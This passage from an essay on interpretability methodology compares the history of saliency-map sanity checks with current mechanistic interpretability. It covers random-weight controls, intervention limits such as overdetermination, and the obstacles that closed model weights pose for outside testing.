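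The three papers also took different routes through peer review. The constant-shift paper went from a NIPS workshop to a book without appearing at a main conference. The randomization and ROAR papers also began at workshops, but NeurIPS later published them, in 2018 and 2019 respectively.

The public reviews of the randomization paper were less enthusiastic than its later reputation suggests. At NeurIPS 2018 (then called NIPS), one reviewer gave it 7 out of 10 but would not have argued strongly against rejecting it. A second put it just below the bar for acceptance because it lacked measurements that the reviewer thought were easy to get. The third raised their score to 8 after the researchers added more methods and some ImageNet results.

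That third reviewer had also complained that the paper did not say which methods people should use. The published version has a sentence naming two methods that pass and two that fail. If the researchers added that sentence in response to the complaint, peer review helped produce the short verdicts that later papers repeat without the details.

### The precedent as a warning

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, were among the first to draw a general lesson from the saliency tests. They argued that interpretability research relied too much on intuition. A striking picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and researchers rarely said in advance what result would prove them wrong.

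They illustrated what they wanted instead by strengthening a vague claim about neurons in steps. The claim "If selective neurons matter, we should find some" can hardly fail, because a large network will contain some neurons that respond mostly to one thing. A stronger version predicts that switching off the neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective those neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by a direction spread over many neurons. If the rival is right, removing that direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

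They added evidence that saliency maps had not helped people predict what a network would do. In a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people who saw maps for a network that answers questions about images predicted its behaviour no better than people who saw none. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak benefit.

Leavitt and Morcos overstated the evidence when they wrote that "many" methods had produced nearly identical maps after the weights were reset. Only the two guided methods had clearly failed in this way. This does not undermine their broader argument, which also draws on the constant-shift test, the user studies and a second case, research on single neurons.

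The second case is closer to mechanistic interpretability than saliency maps are. Radford and colleagues had found a neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later switched it off, and the network still detected sentiment almost as well. So a neuron can track a concept closely even when the network doesn't need that neuron.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a May 2025 essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, lists saliency maps among several disappointments. The list also includes feature visualization, a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, and a months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model that only partly explained one task. It ends with sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority in March 2025. According to the essay, they had done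 worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The argument from this track record is that each technique caused excitement and none lasted, so the next one probably won't either. Its strength depends on which techniques belong on the list. Saliency maps score a network's inputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies its internal parts, so the failure of saliency maps is indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott treat saliency as a single method whose output "barely changed" when researchers randomized layers. That is true of guided backpropagation, the method in their illustration, but not of the gradient map or Grad-CAM. They date the finding to 2020, apparently meaning the 2018 paper.

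The DeepMind result is better evidence for their view, because it concerns the tool in question and a practical task. However, representation engineering, the alternative they recommend, needs the same scrutiny. It finds and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. They describe using it to make models more honest and harder to attack, but the essay reports no comparison with random patterns.

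*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the broadest version of the warning. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

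The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, summarized each layer's activations by their main directions of variation, and tested whether each direction correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which about 5 in 100 would pass by chance. The paper notes that a standard correction for repeated testing would remove them.

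The other result from the same random network was that a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted sentiment better than chance. This is probably because a word like "wonderful" gets the same starting numbers wherever it appears, which would also explain why sparse autoencoders find readable items in random models. Correcting for luck does not help here, because the effect is real even though it has nothing to do with what the network learned.

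*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar false findings for saliency maps, classifiers trained on activations, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits (small sets of network parts that carry out a task). If all of these methods produce explanations for random networks, the problem is not limited to a few badly designed saliency maps.

### Reasons to doubt the parallel

The first reason is that mechanistic interpretability researchers can test an explanation by changing the part it names. Leavitt and Morcos praised this approach in work by Bau and colleagues, who identified groups of units in an image generator and used them to make windows or people appear and disappear. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) concludes that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, because its hypotheses can more often be shown to be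 false.

The second is planted ground truth. Researchers can train a language model to have a hidden quirk, as in *The Model Organism Lottery*, or build artificial activations from known directions, and then check whether a tool finds what they planted. This is an advantage over judging maps by eye, but saliency researchers had it too. They planted patterns in DNA sequences in 2016 and hospital tags in X-rays later, and doctors and engineers went on using maps that nobody had tested this way. Finding a planted answer also shows only that a tool can find that kind of answer, and a quirk trained in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

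The third reason is that the field now publishes its own negative results. Anthropic's first major paper on sparse autoencoders included a comparison with a shuffled network, whereas no such comparison was published for guided backpropagation until almost four years after the method was introduced. DeepMind reported disappointing results from its own approach. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, so many of the people writing about the field's unsolved problems also work on them.

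This contrast is smaller than it looks, because insiders also ran the saliency tests. Anthropic's early control, on a one-layer model, did not prevent later problems with automatic scores in larger models. Repeating a control whenever the models or measures change does more than publishing it once.

### What an intervention can settle

Optimists think that interventions supply the ground truth that saliency maps lacked. If switching off part of a network changes its behaviour as predicted, the explanation has passed a test that no edge detector could pass. The main reason for doubt, given in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is that large networks often have several independent ways of producing the same output, which philosophers call overdetermination.

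Suppose a unit fires if either of two earlier units, A or B, is on, and both are on for every input in a study. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. A researcher might then keep A and switch off everything else, a common way to test a circuit. The unit still fires, so "the unit reads A" looks like a full explanation. But "the unit reads B" passes the same test, and the two explanations contradict each other.

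Switching off A and B together shows what is going on. So more interventions solve the problem, provided someone thinks of the right ones. With 100 candidate parts, there are 4,950 pairs to try and far more groups of three or more. Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively in small networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. They also found explanations for random networks.

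Another intervention replaces the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on a different input, as in the test that made the network place Paris in Japan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as more discriminating than switching parts off. But a high score for one explanation doesn't rule out a different one, and if the method of matching the explanation to the network is flexible enough, researchers can get a high score even when the network doesn't work as the explanation describes.

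Deleting pixels was also an intervention, and it caused problems because the altered images were unlike anything the network had seen. Activations that a researcher sets by hand can be just as unfamiliar to the layers above. Leavitt and Morcos raised a related problem about neurons that respond mostly to one class. Switching off such a neuron shows what happens to a network that learned to rely on it, but not whether a network needs such neurons at all. They tested this by training networks with a penalty on these neurons, and the networks did about as well without them, and sometimes better.

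Interventions do work well for narrow predictions. For example, Bricken and colleagues' result from switching off the DNA item doesn't depend on that item being the only one involved. Problems arise when researchers go from "this part affects the behaviour" to "this is how the network does it". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* says the second claim would require a part that stays the same part across settings, effects that researchers can predict, and a clear standard for success or failure. It concludes that current causal work still has structural limits that make these requirements hard to meet.

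Some researchers accept this and pursue a more modest goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model that answers a stated set of questions, and that there is no single correct one. Someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm can still use the framework, since finding that algorithm requires evidence that excludes the others. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

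### Which random control is right

Researchers can agree to use a random control and still disagree about what to randomize, and much of the argument over the 2018 tests was about this. Yona and Greenfeld wanted comparisons across tasks, and LRP's inventors objected to resetting only the top layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several controls for networks in general, and they answer different questions:

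- Resetting every weight shows whether training made any difference to the finding.
- Resetting one block of layers shows whether the finding depends on what that block learned.
- A partly trained copy shows whether the finding was already there early in training.
- Rotating the activations, which keeps all distances and angles but mixes the units together, shows whether the finding depends on particular units.

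The last of these shows how a control can mislead. Turning the activations (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). This rotation is a fair test of the claim that the first unit stands for cats, because that claim should no longer hold after it. But a sparse autoencoder can rotate its whole dictionary to match and reconstruct the activations exactly as well as before, so it would "fail" to beat this control however much it had learned. A control has to destroy what the researcher claims to have found and leave the rest alone.

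The full reset has the opposite weakness, because it is often too easy to pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a check a low bar. A classifier could do better on a trained network than on a random one even if it detects information that the network contains but never uses.

The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave controls out. The paper points out that many controls need no new training, and that the number of random draws only limits how small a p-value can be. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if only the control's randomness were producing it. With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough to get just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Controls for sparse autoencoders take more computation because each random network needs its own dictionary.

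### Closed models

The randomization tests require access to a network's weights, and in 2018 the testers could download those of a widely used classifier. Many of today's most capable language models are closed, so outsiders can send them text but can't see or reset their weights. If a company publishes a finding about such a model's internals, only the company can run the randomization tests.

This matters less when a study is testing a method. Adebayo and colleagues did not need to test every classifier to show that guided backpropagation barely uses the upper layers, and a tool that finds "concepts" in an open model with random weights is suspect on any model. Heap and colleagues used Pythia, and Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma and Llama, but their questions apply to closed models too.

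A good result on an open model is harder to transfer. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew, so a control that worked on a small model may stop working on a large one. Outside researchers need the weights of much larger models to check whether the gap stays small, closes or widens again in them.

Outsiders can run some tests without a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested a commercial X-ray program by giving it altered images. Outsiders could do something similar with a closed language model only if the company let them see an interpretability tool's explanations as well as the model's answers. They could then check whether the explanations change when the answers do, but not what the tool would report for an untrained copy of the model.
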